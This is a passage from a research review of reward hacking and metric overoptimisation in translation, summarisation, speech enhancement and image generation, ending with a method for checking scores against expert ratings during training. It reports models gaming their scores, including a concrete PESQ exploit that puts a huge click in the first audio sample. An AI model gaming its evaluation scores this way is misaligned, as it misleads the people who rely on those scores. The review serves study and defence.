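| English–German, small model | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 | 3.90 |
| English–French, small model | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 | 4.05 |

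The COMET-QE reranker raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating on all four tests, though one of the drops in human rating was negligible. Annotators who marked individual errors in the English–Russian translations counted 80 critical errors with this reranker and 49 with beam search.

The tuned reranker did better than beam search in every case, but its gains in these ratings were statistically significant only for the small models. MBR decoding with COMET also produced significant gains for both small models and almost no change for the large ones. So selecting translations by metric could help in 2022, mainly when the translations were weak to start with.

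### 128 candidates and six language pairs

The most thorough human test came two years later, with a stronger translation system. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro language model to write 128 candidate translations of each source text. They selected among these using each of 17 metrics separately, and also using groups of metrics (ensembles).

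Raters then judged the output of the more promising methods on 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English. They used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a protocol designed for professional translators, in which the rater marks every error with its type and severity. The errors add up to a score from 0 to 25, where lower is better.

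Selection by a single metric generally failed to beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse:

- Chinese into English, with MBR decoding by MetricX, a neural metric from Google
- English into Malayalam, with reranking by MetricX-QE, its reference-free version
- English into Malayalam, with MBR decoding by IndicCOMET, a version of COMET for Indian languages
- English into Swahili, with reranking by the reference-free version of AfriCOMET, which is for African languages

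Other neural metrics had scored those translations as significantly better than greedy decoding. A metric can therefore be misleading for evaluation even if it was not the one used for selection, contrary to what researchers had often assumed. For example, averaged over 14 language pairs, the translations selected by MetricX-QE scored better than greedy decoding on MetricX, both sizes of XCOMET (a newer relative of COMET) and three versions of CometKiwi, but people rated them worse.

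Some held-out scores did reflect the problem. For the same selections, COMET22 (another version of COMET) fell from 85.2 to 84.4, BLEURT (also a neural metric) from 77.3 to 75.6, and chrF from 57.2 to 49.3. But a developer without human ratings would have seen six neural scores rise and two fall, with no good way to tell which were right.

An ensemble of metrics did beat greedy decoding. It ranks the 128 candidates under each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. The most successful version combined neural metrics with word-overlap formulas. It improved significantly on greedy decoding (p < 0.001) and had the best human score in every language pair except English–Hindi. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that different metrics overrate different bad translations, so a candidate that exploits a flaw in one metric scores lower on the others.

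One example comes from a Chinese text about an online order. The customer has phoned to ask whether the goods have shipped, and the seller answers that they haven't yet, but can go out in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." MBR decoding with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL picked a smoother but inaccurate sentence, in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet.

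The rater gave the greedy version 1 error point and the "in stock" version 11. MetricX, on which lower is also better, gave them 0.659 and 0.259, so it rated the mistranslation much better. CometKiwi23-XXL and COMET22 both scored the mistranslation well below the greedy version. The sentence selected by the ensemble didn't contain the mistake and was almost identical to the greedy one, though the rater gave it 2 error points for clumsy grammar.

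### Why earlier studies favoured single metrics

Several studies from 2022 and 2023 found that people preferred translations selected by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that later results differ because translation systems improved. In the earlier work, raters scored professional human translations above the systems' output. In the 2024 experiment, greedy decoding beat the human translations in all six language pairs. If older systems often wrote awkwardly, a metric could help by choosing smoother sentences. A recent language model already writes smoothly, so a metric has less to improve, and the harm from its errors can outweigh the gain.

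Ratings of Chinese user reviews translated into English fit this account. The table gives average error points per segment.

| Method | Fluency | Accuracy | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.51 | 1.23 | 0.54 | 2.28 |
| MBR decoding with MetricX | 0.22 | 2.36 | 0.35 | 2.93 |
| Best ensemble | 0.34 | 1.35 | 0.36 | 2.06 |

Selection with MetricX more than halved the fluency errors but nearly doubled the accuracy errors. The ensemble kept part of the fluency gain and lost little accuracy. The 2022 results, in which the small models benefited most, are consistent with the same explanation, but it is still a hypothesis because none of these studies varied the quality of the translation system while holding everything else fixed.

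Kovacs and colleagues also suggest a more specific cause: MetricX compares a candidate only with the other candidates and never with the source, so fluent but invented content scores well if it appears in many of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because reranking with MetricX-QE, which does use the source, raised the accuracy errors in the same user reviews to 2.20.

Unfamiliar subject matter, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, had no clear effect. A better choice of metric probably wouldn't have helped much, because no single metric agreed closely with the raters. The highest Kendall's tau was 0.34 for Chinese–English and 0.13 for English–German. These values may be lower than they would be on a random sample of candidates, because metrics had already selected the translations.

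Only one rater marked each translation. The same person marked all the versions of a given source text, so a strict rater would not put one method at a disadvantage. But without a second rating there is no way to measure how far raters agreed, and a single rater's taste could have affected the results for a language pair. All the translations came from one model.

### Metric interference

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) give the name "metric interference" to the general problem of using the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference is direct when the metric is used to select the final outputs, as in MBR decoding, and indirect when it affects the model through training data or rewards.

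They ran MBR decoding on 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and scored the results with a range of metrics. These are the figures for English into Chinese, where the effects were strongest:

| Metric | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| CometKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
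| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |

By a rule of thumb from earlier research, people would prefer the new system more than 90% of the time if it gains more than one COMET point. Pombal and colleagues warn that this rule probably overstates the improvement here. But the fall in chrF doesn't prove that the translations got worse, because chrF also gives lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference.

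To separate the two, they looked at single segments and also compared the 7B model with its 70B version, both with greedy decoding, so that no metric influenced the translations. When the larger model replaced the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of segments. When MBR decoding with COMET replaced greedy decoding, the two moved together on about 63% of segments, but on roughly a third COMET rose while chrF fell. That third was enough to make the metrics disagree about the system as a whole. Segments with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average.

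The distortion also appeared when Pombal and colleagues replaced chrF with human ratings from the 2024 WMT evaluation, so chrF's penalty for paraphrase can't explain it. It appeared in COMET scores too, though less strongly, when they selected translations with BLEURT. Language-model judges had the same problem. Selecting Chinese-to-English translations with Prometheus 2, an open judge model, raised their Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered their COMET and chrF scores.

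A simple model explains why a related held-out metric misleads. Suppose two metrics, S₁ and S₂, each equal quality Q plus a shared bias B plus some noise of their own. All the parts are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1 for quality, 0.5 for the shared bias and 0.5 for each metric's noise. The two metrics then have a correlation of 0.75, which is also the figure that Pombal and colleagues report for COMET and BLEURT on single segments. Among outputs that score s on the first metric, the averages are

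$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S_1 = s] = \frac{1}{2}\,s, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_2 \mid S_1 = s] = \frac{1 + 0.5}{2}\,s = 0.75\,s$$

If selection raises the first metric by 2 points, quality rises by 1 point and the held-out metric by 1.5. A metric without the shared bias would rise by 1, the true gain. Noise found only in the first metric doesn't distort the check, but any gain in the shared bias raises the held-out metric as if quality had improved. Neural translation metrics probably share a lot of bias, because their developers train similar networks on similar human ratings. The model is also a mild case, because quality always rises in it, whereas in the 2024 experiment quality sometimes fell while related metrics rose.

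### Filtering training data with a metric

Interference was milder when the metric was used only to select the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2B, a small language model, on 80,000 examples each from a pool of 10 million translated examples. One copy got a random sample, and each of the others got the examples that scored highest on one reference-free metric.

Filtering with CometKiwi raised the English–Chinese results on all nine metrics. CometKiwi rose from 67.79 to 72.99, and chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. When word-overlap formulas and neural metrics improve together, the most likely explanation is that the translations got better, but no human raters checked this result.

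Filtering with each metric (MetricX, xCOMET or CometKiwi) gave the best scores on that same metric. The metrics could therefore not show which filter was best, though they could show that filtering beat a random sample.

### Correcting the score with other metrics

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction called MintAdjust. It relies on the finding that interference changes how one metric relates to the others. The version they tested works as follows:

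1. Take translations from a system that did not use metrics for selection, and score them with COMET and with four other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each segment's COMET score from the other four scores.
3. For the system that did use COMET for selection, replace its real COMET scores with the predicted ones.

If COMET has risen more than the other metrics would predict, the prediction removes the excess. The method needs no human ratings, but the other metrics are also partly distorted, so it can't remove a bias that all the metrics share.

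The test case was a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET for MBR decoding. In the 2024 WMT evaluation, it came first in all 11 language pairs by automated metrics, but not by human ratings. Pombal and colleagues compared it with the other systems and used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric matched the human ratings. For each pair of systems, this measure subtracts the difference between the human and metric p-values from 1. P-values of 0.02 and 0.10 would give 0.92.

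| Score | All comparisons | Comparisons with three strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust had the highest average in both columns, but over all comparisons it led uncorrected COMET by only 0.0001. Its lead of 0.007 for strong systems is based on about 30 comparisons. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.866 over all comparisons, a much larger gain, but this version was the best of many tried on the same data.

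Even without correction, COMET's scores matched the human verdicts at least as well as the held-out metrics did, although COMET had been used to choose the translations, so replacing it with xCOMET or MetricX would have gained nothing here. Averaging several metrics' uncorrected scores segment by segment did slightly better against strong systems (0.676) than averaging their scores for whole systems (0.648), presumably because whole-system averages hide the minority of segments where the metrics disagree.

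### Metric-tuned systems in the WMT evaluations

A year later, in August 2025, the WMT organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that their automated ranking might favour systems that used reranking or MBR decoding, and said that human ratings would replace it. For most language pairs, the ranking, called AutoRank, averaged scores from three neural metrics, including XCOMET-XL, and two language-model judges that used a grading prompt called GEMBA.

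AutoRank placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that its developers trained it with reinforcement learning, using XCOMET-XXL and a GEMBA judge as rewards. AutoRank used a smaller XCOMET and ran GEMBA on different language models, so these metrics were related to the training rewards but not identical to them. Human raters put the system in a statistical tie for first place in only two of those 15 pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean.

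The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall in the human evaluation. Human scores run from 0 to 100, and 1.0 is the best possible AutoRank.

| Language pair | AutoRank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | AutoRank, Gemini | People, Shy-hunyuan-MT | People, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
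| English–Italian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |

An extreme case was English into Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT again came first by AutoRank but human raters gave it 3.2 points, compared with 77.0 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that reference-free metrics usually can't detect because their input doesn't specify the target language. This probably explains much of the gap. The metrics had this flaw from the start, and a system could benefit from it without being trained on them.

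Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on metrics and was still the best entry in the category for systems under limits on size and training data, which it won in 10 language pairs. The comparison can't show whether the metric rewards helped or hurt, because people did not rate a version trained without them. *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization* (Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues, 2025) separately trained a translation model on the preferences of a reference-free metric, and human evaluation confirmed that the model improved. A metric can therefore be a useful training target even when related metrics exaggerate the result.

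In 2025, AutoRank also decided which systems people would rate, usually about 18 per language pair, and systems that missed the cut kept their automated rank as the official result. A system tuned to the metrics could therefore take a place from one that people would have rated higher. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would rate every system that year, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics". WMT (2026) allowed an exception for obviously bad outliers. To keep the cost down, the organisers planned to have raters compare systems directly and to use the ratings as they came in to sample weaker systems less and less.

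## Human judgements of summaries, speech and images optimised for a score

In most of the translation studies, people rated outputs at only one or two levels of optimisation pressure. Such ratings show whether optimising for a metric helped, but not where it stops helping. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI asked people to judge a series of summarisers, each optimised more strongly for the same score than the last.

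### Summaries under increasing pressure

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. They trained a reward model on paid labellers' choices between summaries, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to increase the summariser's reward.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" tested how far summarisers could be optimised against a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, using a different KL penalty for each summariser. Halving the penalty from 0.10 to 0.05 let the KL divergence grow from 3.8 to 19.0. Labellers compared the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher rewards went with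 worse summaries.

One over-optimised summariser had a KL divergence of 250. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It described an employee, a roommate and a landlord as stubborn in nearly the same words, and ended those summaries with a misspelt plea for help. Its summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

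The plea may come from a flaw in the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues tested a later reward model of the same size on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. Adding "What should I do?" to a summary raised its score about 66% of the time. Around two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, where such questions are common, so the reward model could have learned to associate them with quality. With a 6.7-billion-parameter model, adding the question raised the score only about 26% of the time.

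The same method worked well when training stopped earlier. The paper's main 6.7B summariser, trained against a newer reward model, had a KL divergence of 14. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length.

ROUGE, the word-overlap formula, did much worse as a target than the reward models. The researchers used best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, picking the summary that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. With ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n, and the labellers' preference at that peak was substantially lower. Labellers also found best-of-n and reinforcement learning about equally good at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the model further from its starting point. This fits the later gold-model experiments, in which the two methods also looked more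 alike when compared by reward than by KL divergence.

ROUGE also became a less useful measure as the summaries improved. The table shows how often two judges picked the same summary from a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Source of both summaries | Two labellers | Labeller and 6.7B reward model | Labeller and ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model, before reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
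| 6.7B model, before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B model, after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

After training, ROUGE agreed with the labellers no more often than chance, while picking the longer summary matched their choice 55.8% of the time. Part of the fall in ROUGE's agreement arose because labellers also agreed less with each other, probably because the trained model's summaries were closer in quality and harder to tell apart. The reward model's agreement with labellers fell by about as much as their agreement with each other, so its fall is weak evidence that training had made it less reliable. At the usual sampling setting, the trained models also had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the untrained ones, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have kept the models that people liked less.

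### A speech formula and a single click

Unlike a reward model, which can improve with more comparisons, the speech-quality score PESQ is a fixed formula whose flaws don't change. De Oliveira and colleagues trained the same network in three ways to remove noise from speech. The first version was trained to minimise the mean squared error between its output and the clean recording, and the second to maximise PESQ. The third was trained to maximise PESQ and distortion together, which the researchers hoped would expose loopholes in the formula.

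The table compares the first two with the untreated recordings on the test set. Higher is better, except for word error rate.

| Measure | Untreated | Trained on squared error | Trained on PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PESQ | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| POLQA, the official successor to PESQ | 3.11 | 3.87 | 1.46 |
| DNSMOS, which needs no clean original | 2.69 | 3.13 | 2.06 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio | 8.4 dB | 18.8 dB | −19.8 dB |
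| ESTOI, a measure of intelligibility | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Word error rate of a speech recogniser | 8.3% | 7.6% | 8.5% |

The model trained on PESQ scored worse than no treatment on four of the five other measures. A ratio of −19.8 dB means the distortion carried about 95 times as much energy as the speech. The recogniser still recognised nearly as many words as before, so the damage was mainly to how the speech sounded. Held-out scores showed the problem much more clearly here than in translation, perhaps because these measures work in very different ways, while neural translation metrics are similar.

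The ten audio experts rated recordings from 0 to 100, and their ratings agreed with the held-out scores. They rated the model trained on squared error highest of the three models, and both models trained on PESQ below the untreated recordings. The model trained on PESQ alone came last, probably because it added high-pitched noises. PESQ was a reasonable guide when it wasn't being optimised, since the squared-error model also had a higher PESQ score than the untreated recordings.

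The third model used a cruder method, adding a click at the start of each recording so loud that the rest became inaudible by comparison. To test the click alone, the researchers replaced the first sample of each noisy recording with a fixed large number and changed nothing else. The best value was typically 666, whereas samples in ordinary digital audio lie between −1 and 1. This raised the average PESQ from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

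The trick works because of level alignment, the step in which PESQ adjusts for differences in loudness. PESQ estimates loudness by adding up the squares of all the samples. Suppose a three-second recording has 48,000 samples whose squares average 0.0025, for a total of 120. The click adds 666², or 443,556, which makes the estimated power about 3,700 times too high. Because of this error, the later steps severely underestimate the difference between the noisy recording and the clean one.

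PESQ does not detect the click because the click is in the first sample. PESQ analyses sound in short overlapping stretches and fades each one in from zero, so the first sample is multiplied by zero. The guidance for PESQ recommends at least half a second of silence at the start and end of a recording, and a recording that starts with a click does not follow it.

De Oliveira and colleagues then repaired this step in a differentiable version of PESQ. They replaced the sum of squares with the 85th percentile of the squared samples, multiplied by the number of samples. One extreme value hardly affects a percentile, so the click no longer raised the score. The repaired version still had a Pearson correlation of 0.973 with ordinary PESQ on the test set.

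The repair did not help against the model trained on PESQ alone, which had never used the click. Another experiment showed that PESQ could still be exploited without the click. Instead of training a network, the researchers directly adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings to raise PESQ, keeping the first and last few hundred samples fixed to prevent a click. Average PESQ rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73 and the other held-out measures also got worse. For some recordings, ordinary PESQ eventually fell while the differentiable version kept improving, so the optimiser was exploiting small differences between the two versions.

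The tricks a model learns depend on its random starting parameters and the exact training objective, and De Oliveira and colleagues warn that another run might not produce the same ones. A developer can therefore close every loophole that one model exploits, and the next model may still exploit a new one.

### Image scores judged mostly by eye

Image generators have shown similar behaviour, but there is less evidence from human raters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2, a model that predicts which images people prefer. The HPSv2 score kept rising throughout, but at around step 160 the images became garish and over-saturated. Training against another reward model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark. The researchers judged both failures by eye, and no independent raters checked them.

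The model trained on HPSv2 improved on some automated measures and got worse on another. Three quality scores not used in training rose slightly, including ImageReward, from 1.27 to 1.34. The model's score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether images contain the requested content. Five annotators checked that judge on 400 items, and it matched their majority verdict 83% of the time. But they were deciding whether an image showed a requested detail, so their answers provide little evidence about saturation. The UnifiedReward model improved on the same test, to 63.6, even as its images became darker.

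Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to GRPO measuring each image's score in standard deviations from the group's average. If four images of similar quality score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303, the best is 1.34 standard deviations above average, the same as if they had scored 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. Training therefore favours the best image equally strongly in both cases, even though the differences in the first are 100 times smaller.

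Their remedy is to have a model compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. This can't be the whole answer, because in the example the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the best image is still 1.34 standard deviations above average. Win rates do limit the influence of a single extreme score, and a model that sees two images side by side may rank them more accurately. In a control run, the researchers turned UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates and saw much less darkening, again judged by eye.

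Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared what different scores encourage. They trained another generator, Janus-Pro, on each of four targets and inspected the results themselves:

- HPSv2 led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours, with less attention to where objects should be.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present, led to simple scenes with the objects in the centre.
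- ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt, had a similar effect.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together gave steadier improvement, but the images still looked unrealistic.

All four produced physical impossibilities such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets. To test whether the scores could detect such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images from the same prompts. People had labelled one image in each pair as free of these faults and the other as containing them.

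| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPSv2's accuracy was close to chance. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so training on their scores would do little to encourage or remove the faults. ArtifactReward, which the paper introduces, is a vision-language model whose prompt the researchers tuned on about 200 labelled images, and this tuning gives it an advantage on this kind of test.

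The pairs are the only human evidence in the study, and they test the scores, not the trained generators. The study also does not fully show that training caused the physical faults. None of the four targets meaningfully raised ArtifactReward during training, so the faults did not go away. Some of them were probably there from the start, in which case optimisation failed to correct them but did not create them.

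Results from a benchmark judged by GPT-4o rather than by people suggest that the effect of training on HPSv2 depends on the starting model. The training improved the 1B version of Janus-Pro in realism (from 0.36 to 0.45), aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. In the 7B version, aesthetics improved, but realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and consistency fell slightly. In translation, too, metrics helped weak systems more than strong ones.

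### An image reward that passed a blind test

In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) report clear success in training a model to score images as people do. Annotators scored images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, on four qualities: match to the prompt, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. A guide gave 15 to 20 example images for each whole-number score on each quality. Annotators also compared images from the same prompt and adjusted scores that were too close together. A 27B vision-language model learned to reason about an image and predict these scores, and a 9B model then learned to give the same scores without writing out the reasoning. On test images, the 9B model agreed with people about which of two images was better 88.6% of the time.

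The researchers then used the 9B model's gradient to train an image generator over 10,000 iterations, and all four scores rose steadily. Professional annotators compared its images with those of the original generator on 400 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and marked each new image as better, the same or worse. With G, S and B for the three counts, the result was

$$\frac{G - B}{G + S + B} = 41.3\%$$

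If there were no ties, the trained generator won on 71% of prompts and lost on 29%. If 30% were ties, it won on 56% and lost on 14%. With one verdict per prompt, the margin of error would be at most 9 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the result.

This training probably succeeded where HPSv2 failed partly because its score covered more of what people care about. The scoring guide deducted points for visible defects, whereas HPSv2 scored the faulty image higher in nearly half of the labelled pairs. Combining several qualities may also have made it harder to raise the score by exaggerating one of them, such as colour. These explanations are plausible but untested, because Jin and colleagues did not train the same generator on HPSv2 for comparison.

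A gentler training method is a less obvious explanation. Hong and colleagues mention earlier researchers who suspected that training directly on a reward's gradient, as in *Z-Reward*, makes exploitation more likely than ordinary reinforcement learning does. The number of steps doesn't settle the question either, because 160 steps of one method and 10,000 of another may change a model by very different amounts.

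When optimisation stops could matter as much as which score is used. The summarisers in the series all used the same reward model and differed only in optimisation pressure, yet the results ranged from clear improvement to near gibberish. Jin and colleagues report human judgements for only one trained generator, compared with the original. Those judgements show that training had helped up to that point, but an earlier checkpoint might have been better still, as it was for the medical model trained with a weak judge.

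### How strong the human tests are

The studies differ a good deal in how much their human evidence can support.

| Study | Who judged the optimised outputs | Blinding | Material | Levels of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labellers, usually one per comparison | Summaries labelled A and B | Reddit posts | Several |
| De Oliveira and colleagues | Ten audio experts, who all rated everything | Random order, no names | Ten random test recordings | One |
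| Wang and colleagues | The authors, by eye | None | Images from successive steps | Several |
| Hong and colleagues | The authors, by eye | None | Selected images | One |
| Jin and colleagues | Professional annotators, number not given | Yes | 400 new prompts | One |

The summarisation study is the most informative about drift because people judged summaries produced under several levels of optimisation pressure. The labellers also had thorough training and regular feedback. In the main evaluation, they agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, and with each other just as often. Individual judgements this noisy are good enough when averaged over many posts. Labels such as A and B can't have done much to hide the source of the most over-optimised summaries, though, since anyone who had seen a few would recognise the style.

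The speech test was small but well controlled. The researchers chose the recordings at random from those longer than four seconds and hid the clean original among the versions to be rated. Everyone heard the same ten recordings, so the 500 ratings are weaker evidence about other recordings. However, the poor POLQA and DNSMOS results on the larger test set make it unlikely that the ten were unusual. The researchers also cut the first half-second and the lowest frequencies from every file to make the third model's speech audible, so the experts did not hear exactly what PESQ had scored. The edit removed the click, so the third model's rating was probably higher than its unedited output would have received.

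Wang and colleagues' own inspection of the images is enough to establish that a picture has turned garish or that a person has an extra arm. It is much weaker evidence of when quality began to decline or by how much, because they knew which images came from later in training and expected them to be worse. Step 160 is therefore best read as the point where the damage became obvious, and quality could have started to fall earlier.

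The *Z-Reward* comparison used the most varied material and was properly blinded, but it comes from the team that built the reward model. If the annotators judged by the same standards as the people who wrote and applied the scoring guide, they would tend to overlook the same faults. The summarisation study has a similar limitation because the labellers who judged the summaries came from the group whose choices had trained the reward model. Both tests can detect a model drifting away from its raters' preferences, but checking the preferences themselves would require raters with no connection to the training data.

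## Checking rank correlation with expert ratings at intervals

In most of the studies so far, people judged the outputs only after training ended. To stop a run before quality falls, a developer needs expert ratings during training and a way to compare them with the score each time.

### How to run the check

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends measuring the link between a score and independent quality judgements on a fixed sample of tasks, then repeating the measurement for each release. Applied to training checkpoints, with some precautions from essay scoring, the check runs as follows:

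1. Before training, choose a fixed set of prompts that resembles real use. Write down the statistic, the number of outputs and the rule for stopping.
2. At each chosen checkpoint, generate new outputs for those prompts and record their scores. If the system uses best-of-n, take the selected outputs.
3. Mix in some outputs from earlier checkpoints that experts have already rated.
4. Shuffle everything, hide the scores and checkpoint numbers, and have at least two experts rate each output.
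5. Calculate the mean rating and the rank correlation between scores and ratings for the new outputs, each with an interval.
6. Compare both results with the baseline from before optimisation, and apply the stopping rule.

The new outputs are essential because a score can be accurate on ordinary outputs but wrong on optimised ones. The old outputs haven't changed, so if their ratings shift, the experts have probably become stricter or more lenient.

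Jarmak warns that an analyst who chooses the statistic after seeing the data can keep changing it, the sample or the threshold until the relationship looks stable. The judge model also has to stay the same, because changing it starts a new series of measurements, even if the prompt stays the same. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, found that metrics they built with one language model worked less well when run with another.

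Jarmak suggests repeating the check on a schedule and whenever optimisation pressure changes materially, for example when a developer enlarges the pool of candidates.

### Correlation within and across checkpoints

In this invented example, experts rate outputs from five checkpoints on a scale from 1 to 10. The last column gives Spearman's rho between the mean automated scores and mean expert ratings of all checkpoints so far.

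| Checkpoint | Mean score | Mean expert rating | Rho so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5.0 | – |
| 2 | 68 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 75 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 81 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 86 | 4.8 | −0.3 |

Over all five checkpoints, the squared rank differences add up to 26, so rho is 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3. The score keeps rising, but quality peaks at checkpoint 3 and ends below where it started.

Rho is a poor test with so few checkpoints. Three checkpoints fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. With five, 34% of the possible orderings (41 of 120) give a rho of −0.3 or lower. The mean ratings and their intervals are better evidence of a decline than the correlation between five pairs of averages.

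The correlation among outputs of a single checkpoint answers a different question, namely whether the score can still tell better outputs from worse ones at that stage of training. It can stay the same throughout the decline. Here are five outputs from checkpoint 3 and five from checkpoint 5:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3, score | 71 | 73 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 75 |
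| Checkpoint 3, rating | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Checkpoint 5, score | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 90 | 86 |
| Checkpoint 5, rating | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

Rho is 0.8 at both checkpoints, even though every score rose by 11 points and every rating fell by 1.1 between them. Rank correlation doesn't change when all the scores or all the ratings shift by the same amount. This could happen if the policy learned to pad every answer and the score rewarded padding. A developer who tracked only the correlation within each checkpoint would miss the fall in ratings, so the check has to include mean ratings too.

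Pooling the ten outputs gives a rho of −0.56. This figure reflects the decline, but it mixes the score's accuracy within a checkpoint with the change between checkpoints, and it depends on how many outputs come from each checkpoint.

### A legal model whose correlation never fell

A real training run shows how a correlation within checkpoints can miss a collapse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions. The score rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. For monitoring only, they used an answer key to grade each output 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no readable answer.

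Sahoo and Shenk calculated a rolling Pearson correlation between the score and the answer-key reward over the latest 128 outputs, or about four training steps. It stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chance alone could move a correlation from 128 independent outputs by up to about 0.17 either way, and the range could be wider here because the outputs were groups of eight answers to only 16 questions. Meanwhile, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

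An alarm set to detect a fall in this correlation would not have gone off, because the correlation was close to zero from the start. Measuring it before training could have shown that the score was already poor.

Comparing checkpoints gave an early warning. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, the average score rose from −0.350 to −0.342 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 44% to 33%, so the two measures ranked the checkpoints in exactly opposite order. Three points are weak evidence, but the fall in accuracy was already large enough to justify a closer look.

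The average answer-key reward would have been much less useful. Before training, the model gave readable answers to 90.0% of the test questions, with 50.0% right and 40.0% wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. After training, it gave readable answers to only 10.9%, with 7.2% right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.035. The average barely moved because giving no readable answer scored better than giving a wrong one.

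The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and outputs had grown to the 256-token limit, so Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or had run out of space. They ran the experiment once, so the exact figures could differ in another run.

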